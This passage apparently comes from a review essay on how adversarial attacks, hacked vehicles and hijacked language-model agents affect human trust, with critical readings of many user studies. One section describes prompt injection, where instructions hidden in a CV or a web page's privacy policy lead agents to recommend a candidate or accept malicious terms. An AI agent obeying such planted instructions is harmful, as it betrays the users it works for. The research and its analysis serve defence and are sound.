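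The comparison was also weaker than it sounds because the random attacks included easy pictures. With 8 easy pictures among the 16, 5 random attacks hit 2.5 easy ones on average, and about 99% of participants in the random groups would have seen at least one attack on an easy picture. Lu and colleagues were in effect comparing about five attacks on easy pictures with two or three. A group with attacks only on hard pictures would have made a better contrast and probably shown a larger gap.

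### How much trust the attacks cost in total

The bird experiment can't show how much trust falls, because all four groups saw attacks and the paper describes no trust rating from before the first one. Suppose people relied on the classifier for 75% of pictures after attacks on easy birds and for 80% after random attacks (invented figures). If they would have relied on it for 95% without any attack, both kinds of attack greatly reduced reliance. If they would have relied on it for 82%, random attacks barely reduced it. The experiment measured only a lower level of trust, though the paper describes the result as a larger decrease.

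Two features of the design also affect the final trust ratings in opposite ways. If every attack succeeded, the classifier got only about two-thirds of the first 16 birds right, compared with its usual 96%, which would lower trust. Participants then saw 10 correct answers in a row before they rated their trust, which may have restored some of it.

Attacks on easy pictures made participants less willing to follow the classifier's later answers. All 10 of those answers were right, so every rejection was a mistake. But participants had no way of knowing that the attacks had stopped, and caution was sensible after what they had seen.

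### A serious error at the end

Lu and colleagues suspect that the choice of wrong species made no difference because two species that are far apart inside the network may look alike to a person. Freel and colleagues avoided this problem by having 117 people rate 30 candidate misclassifications as severe or not, then using the ratings to choose pictures for the main experiment.

The 364 participants in that experiment imagined being either a military operator or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw 14 images with a classifier's label, said whether they agreed with the label, and then saw the correct answer. The classifier made one mistake, on the first image, the last or a random one in between, except in a control group that saw no mistakes. The mistake was always a false alarm about something harmless, and no attacker was involved. The table gives average trust at the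 end on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Severity of the error | First image | Random point | Last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Low | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor errors apparently did not reduce trust, since those averages all lie within 0.06 points of one another. After a severe error on the last image, one participant commented, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The classifier had got the other 13 images right, but the error still left trust 0.68 points, about one standard deviation, below the level in the matching group without errors.

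The two averages in the "no error" column differ by 0.14 points, even though neither group saw a mistake and the severity label means nothing for them. With around 45 people behind each average, that difference may be chance, which is a reason not to read much into the other small gaps in the table. The drop of 0.68 is too large to dismiss this way. However, the evidence that severe errors do more harm when they come late is weaker than it first appears. The interaction between severity and timing was clear with all groups included (p = 0.005), but not once Freel and colleagues left out the groups without errors (p = 0.08). They also report an effect size of 0.04 for severity, while the sums of squares in their appendix give about 0.012.

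Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust most when the stakes are high, but a direct test found no significant difference between their military and social media scenarios (p = 0.58). Trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error in the military scenario, and 0.55 points lower in the social media scenario. Only the military drop was significant, but that doesn't show that the two scenarios differ. Finding out whether military users are less forgiving would require a larger sample.

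The main lesson for adversarial attacks is that a single error can reduce trust if it looks serious enough. An attacker can often choose both the error and when it happens. The result is hard to apply directly to real attacks for two reasons. First, participants saw the correct answer after every image, so they could not overlook the mistake, whereas victims of a real attack often can. Second, the error was a false alarm, whereas a car that misses a stop sign makes the opposite error. Freel and colleagues deliberately left out missed threats because people react to them differently.

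The same pattern could also inflate trust. Freel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a system could put its less accurate outputs early in a session and end on accurate ones, so that users leave with a better impression than its overall accuracy justifies.

### Trust in chatbots after bad news

Unlike the two image experiments, *Evaluating Generative AI Incidents* (Kox and Beretta, 2024) measured trust both before and after exposure to incidents. Its 139 subjects rated their trust in AI chatbots and their attitude towards AI, read five short descriptions of incidents involving generative AI, and then gave the same ratings again. Both ratings fell significantly.

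Participants read about an incident rather than watching their own assistant fail, and they rated AI chatbots in general, so the fall in trust is evidence about reputation more than about experience. The effect on reputation might still matter more in practice, since far more people will read about a successful attack than will ever witness one.

A user who already knows that such failures happen should have less reason to change their mind. Kox and Beretta's results don't obviously support this. Subjects with higher AI literacy used and trusted chatbots more, but the fall in trust after the incidents was unrelated to literacy. This result isn't decisive, because somebody can know a lot about AI without having heard of the particular failures in the stories.

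*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people about ordinary chatbot errors rather than attacks. It asked how their experiences with hallucinations, which are false statements made confidently, had affected their trust. About 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of those with a significant loss had not known about hallucinations before, and probably lost trust when they saw an example during the survey. Others said they trusted the system for some purposes and not for others, which is closer to calibrated trust than a general decline.

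All of these findings are self-reported attitudes, and people's behavior may not change. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that lets readers check a language model's claims against the evidence in scholarly papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the interface (d = 0.44), but how much they relied on the model's answers did not change significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Even so, a fall in ratings like the one Kox and Beretta found should not count as evidence that people will use chatbots less.

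### When somebody hijacks an agent

Language models increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks for users, such as screening job applications or managing email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A hidden note in a CV can be enough to make the agent recommend that candidate.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people working with agents that had been tampered with in this and other ways. The researchers built a platform with nine realistic tasks, a working email client and a real code repository, and told participants to complete the tasks, not to look for attacks. Only 8.6% perceived an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Yet 97% said they trusted AI agents, and 75.3% felt confident they could perceive AI risks. IT experts were often more susceptible than others, apparently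 because they focused more on how the agent worked than on what it produced.

The effect on trust is less clear. Li and colleagues report that over 90% of users became more cautious afterwards, but they describe this group once as users who perceived risks and once as users whom the agent had deceived. The percentage could therefore refer to the roughly 26 people who noticed the attack during the task, or to those who fell for it, who were most of the sample. It is also easy for users to say they will be more careful right after an experiment on deception, and the same paper finds that awareness of a risk often doesn't change what people do.

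Li and colleagues also found that people with a "security mindset", meaning a habit of healthy scepticism, noticed attacks more often and had a lower average trust score than the rest (3.68 against 3.96). This comparison is between different kinds of people, so it does not measure how an attack changes anyone's trust. Contrary to expectation, they also found that security warnings often raised trust in the agent, because users took them as a sign of transparency.

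The argument about easy cases may not carry over to agents for another reason. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, tested six web-browsing agents on manipulated web pages and had 39 people do tasks under the same conditions. One attack, which hid malicious commands in a privacy policy, succeeded in 66 to 74% of cases against agents running on models such as GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek. But 97.4% of the human participants also consented to the malicious policies. A user who would also have clicked "accept" is unlikely to notice that the agent went wrong. Even one who hears about it later may not blame the agent much, because skipping the small print looks less stupid than missing a stop sign does to a driver.

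No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured users' trust before and after they watched injected instructions hijack a language model or an agent. Li and colleagues come closest, and their platform could probably support such a study if it added a trust rating at the start and a second group working with an untampered agent. Research on adversarial examples rarely studies trust either. *Position* searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only 9 that engaged seriously with human factors, of which 4 concerned trust in AI. The search relied partly on keywords and text similarity, so it could have missed some, but even several times as many would be a very small share of the list.

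### Whether lost trust stops an attacker

The same paper, by Fan, Zhang and Yuan, is the source of the claim that attacks limit themselves by driving users away from the system. The authors call this a feedback loop and support it with a simulation of ten tasks in a row, in which the user's reliance changes by a fixed rule:

$$r^*_{i+1} = \alpha\, r^*_i + (1-\alpha)\, r_{i+1}$$

Here $r^*_i$ is the user's running level of reliance at task $i$, and $r_{i+1}$ is a new score based on the AI's latest performance and possibly other factors, such as the task's risk. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the running level counts four times as much as the new score. Reliance starts at 0.8, and whenever it is below 0.7 the user decides without the AI. If a bad output brings a new score of 0.2, reliance falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The user then decides the next task alone, so an attack on that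 task has no effect.

In the simulation, attacking twice out of a possible ten times did the most harm, and further attacks added no harm or even reduced it. The most effective plan was to attack at the beginning and again at the end, with enough correct outputs in between for reliance to recover.

The simulations had no human participants, so they aren't evidence that real users behave this way. The loop is largely built into the rules, because in the main simulation an output always gets a low performance score when a distrustful user overrides it, which reduces reliance further. Real users may never ignore a system completely, and Fan, Zhang and Yuan acknowledge that their model of human behaviour is a simplification. The simulation does show that if trust works roughly this way, an attacker does better with a few well-spaced attacks than with many.

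The bird experiment offers some indirect support, since the errors people can most easily spot reduced reliance the most. But Lu and colleagues attacked none of the last 10 pictures, so they could not observe whether wary participants followed fewer wrong answers. Researchers could easily test this by attacking a few of those pictures too and counting how often people accept the resulting answers. Lu and colleagues' findings also suggest how an attacker might avoid making users wary. Users are least able to check errors on hard pictures, so an attacker who wants to mislead them for as long as possible should attack only those.

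The loop also depends on the attacker wanting users to follow wrong outputs. Lu and colleagues instead considered an attacker who wants people to lose trust in a good system and stop using it. That attacker can continue to benefit after the attacks end, as when participants in their study rejected correct answers about birds that nobody had tampered with.

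## Whether trust recovers when users are told what happened

When an attack has made users wary, the company behind the system will want to regain their trust, and the obvious way to try is to tell them what happened. Whether this should restore their trust depends on whether the system has become any safer.

### Accounts of failures and displays of predictions

An account of the failure gives the reason the system failed, while an explanation display shows why it made a particular prediction. Suppose a car drives through a junction because its classifier mistook a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed limit sign. A saliency map for that prediction might highlight the middle of the sign. The driver learns that the classifier was at least using the right part of the image, and might trust the car a little more for that. But the map could look much the same for a clean sign that was classified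 correctly, so the driver still can't tell when to be careful.

The manufacturer might instead tell the driver, "Someone put stickers on this sign, and our camera misreads signs with stickers like these." The driver can then keep trusting the car at clean signs and watch for stickers, which is calibrated trust in the demanding sense. If the manufacturer adds that it has fixed the problem, the driver may stop watching, which is safe only if the claim is true. The driver usually can't check it, and the company making the claim wants the driver's trust back. Such an account also takes time, because somebody has to investigate the failure first, whereas a car can show a map immediately.

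The accounts that researchers have tested describe how the company behaved after an attack, report a repair, or explain why a system makes mistakes. Some studies of attacked cars gave participants no account, so they show only what people conclude without one.

### Drivers who had to guess what had failed

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) had drivers do a word-search puzzle while a simulated automated car drove them on a motorway. The 37 drivers who finished the study each took three 12-minute drives in varying order. One drive went normally. In another, the turn signals failed to activate as the car overtook, with no warning, which the researchers call a silent failure. In the remaining drive, the explicit failure was a ransom demand for £200 in Bitcoin that appeared on the central touchscreen with the driver's name at the top. Neither failure affected how the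 car drove.

Nobody took over from the car in the normal drive. Six drivers did after the silent failure and nine after the ransom demand, but this difference is not significant. Only one of those six reported noticing the missing signals, so the others may have been reacting to the overtaking manoeuvre itself. Significantly more drivers went back to the puzzle after the silent failure (32) than after the ransom demand (24; p = 0.017).

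The 2023 paper found no significant difference between the three drives on a scale of trust in the situation (p = 0.418), and no change on a longer scale that drivers completed before and after the study. These results do not support the fall in reported trust described in *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, an earlier paper on the same experiment. The 2023 paper's discussion still describes a drop in trust, apparently because drivers who took control gave lower ratings than drivers who did not. But the drivers who took control might have been less trusting from the start.

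The drivers' descriptions suggest what an explanation could have cleared up for them. In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*, Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) asked them whether they had noticed anything abnormal. After the ransom demand, some described spam or a glitch in the tablet, and others said they had been hacked. One asked whether the hack affected the tablet or the automated driving system.

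Only the tablet had been hacked. A driver who knew this would have had good reason to let the car keep driving, while trusting it less with personal data. In this case, telling drivers what had happened could have restored trust that the car's driving deserved. Taking over was also risky, and one driver crashed about four seconds after the ransom demand appeared. The researchers suggest a warning system, independent of the hacked screen, that confirms the state of the vehicle and its automation, but they did not test one.

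Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, found a much clearer fall in reported trust. Their 50 participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi for three rides. One ride was normal. On another, an attacker changed the route without any notice, which they call a passive attack. On a third, the active attack, a message locked the tablet and demanded payment to resume the trip. Average trust on a 5-point scale was 3.42 for the normal ride, 2.79 for the passive attack and 2.62 for the active one. Both drops are more than one standard deviation. (The paper gives two different F values for the effect on trust, 31.74 and 60.53, but either would be highly significant.)

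The two attacks did not differ significantly in their effect on trust, although passengers felt less safe during the active one. Alam and colleagues infer that once something has violated trust, a more severe attack does little further damage in the short term. That is possible, but a difference of 0.17 points may have been too small to detect with 50 people. The attacks also differed in kind, not just severity.

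These passengers had better reasons to lose trust than Payre's drivers did, because the attacks interfered with the trip and the passengers could not take the wheel. Both experiments varied the order of the drives, so some people must have taken the normal drive after an attack. Comparing their ratings with those of people who took it first would show whether trust recovers without users being told what happened, but neither research team reports that comparison.

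### How much a good response is worth

Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiments on what companies do after an attack, reported in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*. The first was online, with 163 usable participants in the UK. They then repeated it with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan, matched on age, gender and attitudes to self-driving cars.

Participants first read a review that rated ten features of a self-driving car, Vehicle X, out of 5 stars. The rating for "cyber readiness", the car's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, was 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars. They then watched an animation from inside the car as it dealt with five buses. At the last bus, the dashboard began to flash and move strangely, and a warning sounded. The researchers told everyone that this was a cyberattack.

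Half of the participants then read that the company had carried out its incident plan, isolated the incident, promptly informed the authorities and customers, and offered compensation. The other half read that it had no such plan and had done none of the rest. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100. For the first experiment, the averages after each company response combine the paper's separate figures for the three readiness ratings.

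| Experiment | Vehicle, before the drive | Vehicle, good response | Vehicle, bad response | Company, good response | Company, bad response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, first (163) | 79.7 | 43.6 | 24.6 | 47.8 | 18.1 |
| UK, second (155) | 76.2 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 20.1 |
| Japan (155) | 65.8 | 43.6 | 27.5 | 48.2 | 27.0 |

Across both responses in the first experiment, trust in the vehicle fell from 79.7 to 34.2 (d = 1.99) and trust in the company from 69.6 to 33.2 (d = 1.51). These are very large effects, but the starting figures came right after a mostly favourable review. Before reading it, the same people rated their trust in self-driving cars in general at 36.6. The attack seems to have removed the trust that the review created, leaving people about as sceptical of Vehicle X as they had initially been of self-driving cars. In the other two experiments, trust in the vehicle ended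 about 9 and 12 points below initial trust in self-driving cars in general.

If the two halves started with equal trust, the fall in trust in the vehicle was 34% smaller after a good response than after a bad one in the first experiment, 22% smaller in the second UK experiment and 42% smaller in Japan. But every group heard about a response, good or bad, so the gap doesn't show how much of the fall a good response prevented. The good response may have repaired trust, or the bad one may have done further damage while the good one did nothing. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues measured trust between the attack and the response, which could have shown which happened, but they used a different set of questions then and don't compare the two measures. Even after a good response, average trust in the vehicle was far from fully recovered, ending 22 to 39 points below where it started.

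The company's response affected trust in the company more than trust in the vehicle. In the first experiment, it accounted for about 29% of the variation in trust in the company that the other factors left unexplained, and 12% for trust in the vehicle. In the later experiments, these figures were 17% and 8%. This is reasonable, since the statements were all about the company's conduct. A company that isolates incidents quickly and warns its customers deserves more trust than one that doesn't, assuming the statements are true. The participants had no reason to doubt the statements, but a real customer might, since they would often come from the company itself.

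The case for trusting the vehicle more is weaker. A company with an incident plan will probably contain the next attack sooner, which makes its cars somewhat safer to ride in. But none of the four good statements said that anyone had found or fixed the vulnerability the attacker used, so participants had no grounds to conclude that the car was now harder to attack.

The star rating for cyber readiness did much less to protect trust. In the first experiment it raised initial trust in the company but not in the vehicle, and many participants evidently did not know what "cyber" meant. Once the researchers defined the term, a high rating raised initial trust in both the company and the vehicle. After the attack, participants who had seen a high rating trusted the vehicle only about 6 points more than those who had seen a low one.

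Marcinkiewicz and colleagues also suggest that a bad response lowers trust more when a high rating has raised expectations. In the first experiment, people shown a high rating and a bad response reported the lowest trust in self-driving cars generally (30.4), but the test for a combined effect was not significant (p = 0.48), so the low figure could easily be chance.

### A repair and a drive without errors

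Everyone in the animation experiments learned of an attack but never rode in the car again. In *The Impact of Cybersecurity Attacks on Human Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Operations* (Lim, Prendez and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, 40 people each took three drives in a simulator: a normal one, one in which attacks repeatedly stopped them from operating the vehicle properly, and a final one without errors. Before the final drive, an "experience and feedback" group received a security update about how the vulnerability had been dealt with, while an "experience only" group did not.

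Marcinkiewicz and colleagues report that trust fell sharply after the attacks and recovered only partially after the error-free drive. The security update made no significant difference to how far trust recovered.

News of a repair may still have an effect. If each group had 20 people, a simple comparison of the groups would have had about a 40% chance of missing an effect as large as the one the company's response had in the first animation experiment. The update might also have failed for reasons a better message could avoid, such as people not believing it or not seeing how it related to what had gone wrong.

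A single drive without errors is weak evidence that a car is safe from attackers, because a vulnerable car also drives well when nobody attacks it. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 50% chance that the car has been repaired, and that an attacker would strike an unrepaired car on one drive in ten. After one drive without errors, the passenger should raise that estimate of repair only to about 53%. The people who heard nothing about a repair were therefore right to remain wary.

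People who were told about the repair had more reason to regain trust, provided that what they were told was true. They might have remained too distrustful, or they might have reasonably suspected that a car with one vulnerability had others. An experiment could separate these reactions by telling some people exactly what the repair covers and then attacking the car in a way it does not cover. Users with well-calibrated trust would trust the repaired function again but stay careful with the car's other functions.

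Researchers can also use behavior, alongside ratings, to track whether trust recovers. Lim, Xu and Rajivan describe a 40-person simulator study with three drives, in which they used body posture, foot movement and use of the vehicle's controls as possible signs of trust. A driver whose foot hovers over the brake may trust the car less than they report on a questionnaire, but hovering could also be good driving practice after an attack and compatible with a fair amount of trust.

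### What carries over from hacked cars to altered signs

Most of these attacks were not adversarial attacks. They took over a screen, a route or the controls, or the researchers did not specify how they worked. The results most likely to carry over to adversarial attacks are that trust can drop a long way after a failure people can see, that people judge the company partly by what it does next, and that one good drive doesn't restore trust.

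The results about repairs carry over less well. A software update can close the hole a hacker used, but a classifier can be fooled by adversarial examples in many ways, and even training it on attacked images does not guarantee that a new attack will fail. "We have fixed it" is therefore harder to justify after an attack with stickers than after a break-in, and a driver who believes it could trust the car too much.

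The vehicle studies also made most of the attacks hard to miss. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues excluded participants who could not correctly describe what the dashboard had done. But most viewers of the stop-sign video in the 2023 survey by Zhang and colleagues did not notice any failure. Telling them what happened would probably lower their trust, and rightly so, because they would learn that a car they thought was working had been fooled. None of these vehicle studies measured trust before and after telling people about an attack they had missed.

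### Telling users why an aid makes mistakes

The best-known evidence that an explanation can restore trust comes from an older study that did not involve attacks. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students photographs of terrain, some with a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid reported whether a soldier was there, sometimes incorrectly. The students initially expected the aid to be good, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids.

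Some students were told that the aid might err because it looked for shapes that people often take, and other things, such as the shading from a tree, sometimes take similar shapes. These students trusted and relied on the aid more. This account of the failure gives a general cause of the mistakes, but it does not show what drove the aid's answer on any particular photograph.

But the account raised trust and reliance even when the aid was unreliable. This is not very surprising, because the statement about shading is as true of an aid that is wrong 5% of the time as of one that is wrong 40% of the time. The students learned why the mistakes happened and apparently worried less about them as a result. This corrected an overreaction only when the aid was reliable.

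The same statement could also have improved their judgement. In an invented example, an aid reports a soldier in 100 photographs, 30 of which contain heavy shading. It is wrong about 15 of those 30 and 5 of the other 70. A student who takes the explanation as reassurance accepts all 100 reports, including the 20 wrong ones. One who takes it as advice about where to look accepts the 70 reports on photographs without heavy shading and checks the other 30, so only 5 wrong reports go unchecked and the student has a chance to catch the other 15.

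An explanation of an adversarial attack can help users judge when to trust the system only if they can see the conditions that cause it to fail. A driver who learns that stickers confuse the camera can look for stickers on signs, but one who learns that infrared light confuses it can't see the light. An accurate explanation of an invisible attack can still justify lower trust wherever attacks are likely, but it can't help the driver tell a tampered sign from a clean one.

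### Explaining a disappointing result

An explanation can also restore trust when nobody knows whether the system made a mistake. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied roughly 100 students in an online course who marked one another's work. An algorithm combined the marks into a grade, adjusting for how harsh and accurate each marker was. One group saw only their grade, a second also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw all of this plus the original marks and the details of the calculation.

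Students who got a lower grade than they had expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Trust was lower again among those who were also shown the original marks and the details. Among students whose grade met their expectations, the amount of information made no difference to trust. The exact pattern is somewhat uncertain because there were fewer than 20 people on average in each combination of the three levels of information and two kinds of student.

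Kizilcec's experiment only indirectly supports the idea that a company should give a short account of an attack and leave out the technical details. A lower grade than a student expected is not evidence that the algorithm failed, since students can overestimate their own work. If the adjustment was fair, the explanation corrected a mistaken suspicion, and the students were right to trust the system again. But the experiment did not establish whether the grades were accurate, so we don't know how much trust they deserved.

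After a successful attack, users are right to be suspicious, because the car did miss the sign. A short, reassuring explanation could remove a useful doubt. Detailed explanations reduced trust in Kizilcec's study, but after an attack a user might need details such as which signs are affected and how often the car still fails on them. A fair test would need to include both harmless disappointments and real failures, and check whether people could tell them apart after reading the explanation.

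## Whether a saliency map helps users catch an attacked prediction

A saliency map appears with the prediction, unlike an account of a failure, so it could warn users before they act on a wrong output. In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) write that users generally can't tell when someone has altered an image, so they depend on explanation maps to reveal the change. McCoppin and colleagues leave open whether the maps help.

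The argument for maps as a safeguard has three premises:

1. An attack visibly changes the map.
2. Users read the change as a sign that the prediction is wrong.
3. They reject that prediction and go on accepting sound ones.

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a jeep as an ambulance. If the saliency map highlights a patch of empty road, a user who finds that odd can reject the label and keep using the classifier. But the map might still highlight the jeep, or the user might assume the classifier detected something in the road. A user who sees a few odd maps might also start rejecting correct labels.

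Three experiments test parts of this argument. They recorded which labels people accepted, rejected or expected from the AI. None measured trust after an attack, so they can show whether maps help people rely on the right outputs, but not whether maps restore trust lost after an attack.

### What people compare a map with

A user who receives an attacked image sees only the saliency map for that image. Comparing it with the map for the clean image would show what the attack changed, but the user doesn't have the clean image. They can only judge the map against what they expect it to look like.

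Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this comparison into a formula. They propose that people start by assuming that the AI sees a picture as they do. People then compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label. With only two possible labels, the formula reduces to this:

$$\frac{P(w \mid e)}{P(t \mid e)} = \frac{P(w)}{P(t)} \times \exp\big(\lambda\,(s_w - s_t)\big)$$

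- $t$ is the true label and $w$ is a wrong one.
- $P(w)$ is how likely the person thinks it is, before seeing the map, that the AI chose the wrong label. $P(w \mid e)$ is the same judgement after seeing the map $e$.
- $s_w$ is how closely the map resembles the one the person would have drawn for the wrong label, from 0 to 1, and $s_t$ is the same for the true label.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is how strongly the person reacts to a difference between the two.

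Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI called the jeep an ambulance, which is odds of 0.25. The map colours a red cross on the door, which fits "ambulance" well (0.8) and "jeep" less well (0.4). With a lambda of 5, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the 20% becomes 65%. If the map had coloured the whole vehicle and fitted both labels equally, the factor would have been 1 and the estimate would have stayed at 20%. (All these figures are invented.)

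Yang and colleagues tested the theory by asking people to predict a classifier's labels for 89 photographs. The theory's predictions for each image correlated strongly with the participants' answers (0.86). If the theory is right, a map helps users only if the attack visibly changes it and it fits one label better than the other. An attack that replaces a label with a similar one may not produce such a map.

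### Attacked pictures of everyday things and dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran the most direct test of maps on attacked images. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of those who passed attention checks, 161 judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and 159 judged pictures of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw 30 test pictures with the AI's label and confidence score, and said whether the label was right. Before each question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three typical pictures of it.

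For each of the two tasks, the researchers used 150 unaltered pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, 150 unaltered ones that it got wrong, and 150 that they had attacked with projected gradient descent. Participants saw a random mix and did not know that it contained any attacks. They fell into five groups of 30 to 35 people for each task:

- The first group saw only the label and the confidence score.
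- A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map.
- A third saw a map from extremal perturbation, a technique that searches for the small regions that best preserve the score for the predicted label.
- A fourth saw an "object map" from a separate network, which marks the most prominent object in a picture without consulting the classifier at all.
- The last group saw no map but the three training pictures with the predicted label that most resembled the input, as measured inside the network.

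The table shows how often each group accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones.

| Display, in addition to the confidence score | Right labels accepted, ImageNet | Ordinary errors rejected, ImageNet | Attacked labels rejected, ImageNet | Right labels accepted, dogs | Ordinary errors rejected, dogs | Attacked labels rejected, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 61% | 71% | 75% | 42% | 68% |
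| Grad-CAM | 89% | 59% | 70% | 78% | 39% | 65% |
| Extremal perturbation | 87% | 60% | 75% | 79% | 32% | 59% |
| Object map | 84% | 60% | 72% | 71% | 46% | 67% |
| Nearest examples | 89% | 63% | 75% | 80% | 33% | 58% |

The percentages for attacked labels are calculated from each group's accuracy over all pictures and over unaltered pictures, both of which Nguyen and colleagues report. About a third of the pictures were attacked. For the nearest examples on ImageNet, the calculation gives 75.06%, and the paper states 75.07%.

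On the attacked ImageNet pictures, Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Users did about 4 points better with extremal perturbation or the nearest examples than with the confidence score alone, but each figure is based on roughly 300 answers, so a gap of up to about 7 points could easily be chance. The clearest results are for attacked dog pictures, where people who saw extremal perturbation maps or nearest examples rejected about 10 points fewer wrong labels than people who saw neither.

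The same two groups accepted slightly more of the correct labels for dogs and rejected fewer of the ordinary errors. They seem to have become more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, whereas a safeguard should make users less willing to accept wrong labels.

The object map is a useful control because it contains no information about what the attack did to the classifier. If a Grad-CAM map worked by revealing the attack, people who saw it should have caught more attacked labels than people who saw an object map. The Grad-CAM group caught slightly fewer in both tasks, although the differences are small enough to be chance. People rejected more correct labels with the object map, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the map's poor quality, which they say made users doubt the AI in general.

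### Why the maps looked convincing

In one attacked picture, the classifier mistakes a collie for a Shetland sheepdog, and both Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation highlight the dog's face. Most people would probably highlight the face to justify either breed. The two similarities in the formula above would then be about equal, so the map would provide no evidence about which breed the AI chose. It can still look like good evidence that the AI is right, because a dog's face is a sensible place to look.

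*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that people tend to conclude the AI is correct when a map highlights an informative part of the image. In several of the experiments it covers, maps failed to help users with wrong predictions, presumably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong ones. An attacked prediction can therefore come with a map that looks normal when the attacker's label is close to the true one, and a user who reasons sensibly from that map will be reassured that the prediction is correct.

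Nearest examples have a different weakness: they can fail when the wrong class looks like the right one. In another attacked picture, the classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, and photographs of real lorikeets let users see that the plumage doesn't match. With the dogs, the nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and most participants couldn't tell the two apart. Nguyen and colleagues chose these pictures to illustrate their results, so the pictures suggest why the displays worked or failed but not how often each reason applied.

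Understanding how saliency maps work may not help users catch many more attacks. The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdocs in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM rejected 32 of 46 attacked labels (70%), about the same rate as the lay users. The six who saw nearest examples rejected 47 of 64 (73%). This is weak evidence because so few people took part.

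### People against the AI alone

Nguyen and colleagues also compared people with the AI on its own. For unaltered pictures, they automatically accepted the AI's label if its confidence was at least 55% on ImageNet or 50% on dogs, and rejected it otherwise. They then estimated how well people and the AI alone would do on the original collections, where easy pictures are much more common than in the experiment.

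On ImageNet, the AI alone would judge 80.8% of its labels correctly. People would reach 84.8% with only the confidence score and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. Part of the gain from heatmaps came from people accepting more correct labels on easy pictures, where Grad-CAM raised acceptance from 92% to 98%. People rejected ordinary errors about as often as they did without it. On dog pictures, the AI alone reached 81.1%, and people did worse than that with the confidence score alone or with any of the heatmaps. Only people shown nearest examples did slightly better, at 82.9%.

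For attacked pictures, the paper assumes that the AI alone is right 0% of the time, which understates what the AI could do and makes any human help look impressive. The researchers divided the attacked pictures into three equal sets, as they did the unaltered ones, so a third should have confidence scores below 30% and another third between 40% and 60%. The rule used for unaltered pictures would therefore have rejected at least a third of the attacked labels, and perhaps as many as two-thirds. People still did better than this rule on ImageNet, but the groups that rejected 58% or 59% of the attacked labels on dogs may not have.

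A determined attacker could also make the task harder by aiming for high confidence every time, but would probably want a fainter change than the one in this study. The researchers let each colour value move by up to 16 steps out of 255 because weaker attacks often stopped working once the pictures were saved as JPEG files. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses half that strength for its example of a "highly perturbed image". Nguyen and colleagues assume that the traces of the attack were too small to influence anyone. If some people did notice them, the rejection rates in all five groups would be too high, but the comparison between the groups would still be fair.

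The biggest difference between the experiment and ordinary use is how often the AI was wrong. Two-thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, whereas most users rarely or never meet attacks. Suppose 1,000 dog pictures contain 990 with right labels and 10 attacked ones, and people behave as they did in the experiment. With only the confidence score, they reject 246 right labels and 7 attacked ones. With extremal perturbation, they reject 208 right labels and 6 attacked ones. The map therefore leads them to accept 38 more right labels and one more attacked one, which is worthwhile for sorting holiday photographs but not for tasks where accepting an attacked label does more than about 40 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Real users would presumably reject fewer labels once they saw that most were right, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the map's usefulness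 depends on how common attacks are.

### Predicting mistakes on pictures that nobody altered

Maps did much better in an experiment with natural adversarial images. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, showed 160 people 89 photographs and asked them to predict which of two labels a classifier had chosen. One option was always the true label. The other was the classifier's wrong label or, when the classifier was right, the category it most often confused with the true one. The participants were in four equal groups, which saw no explanation, saliency maps, example pictures from both categories, or maps and examples together.

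The paper reports its results as logistic regression coefficients, which convert to probabilities by $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a natural adversarial image without an explanation, $z$ is −1.06, so a typical participant predicts the classifier's label correctly 26% of the time. Showing a saliency map adds 1.01 to $z$, bringing it to −0.05 and raising the probability to 49%. The table gives the remaining values.

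| Explanation | AI right, ordinary photograph | AI wrong, ordinary photograph | AI wrong, natural adversarial image |
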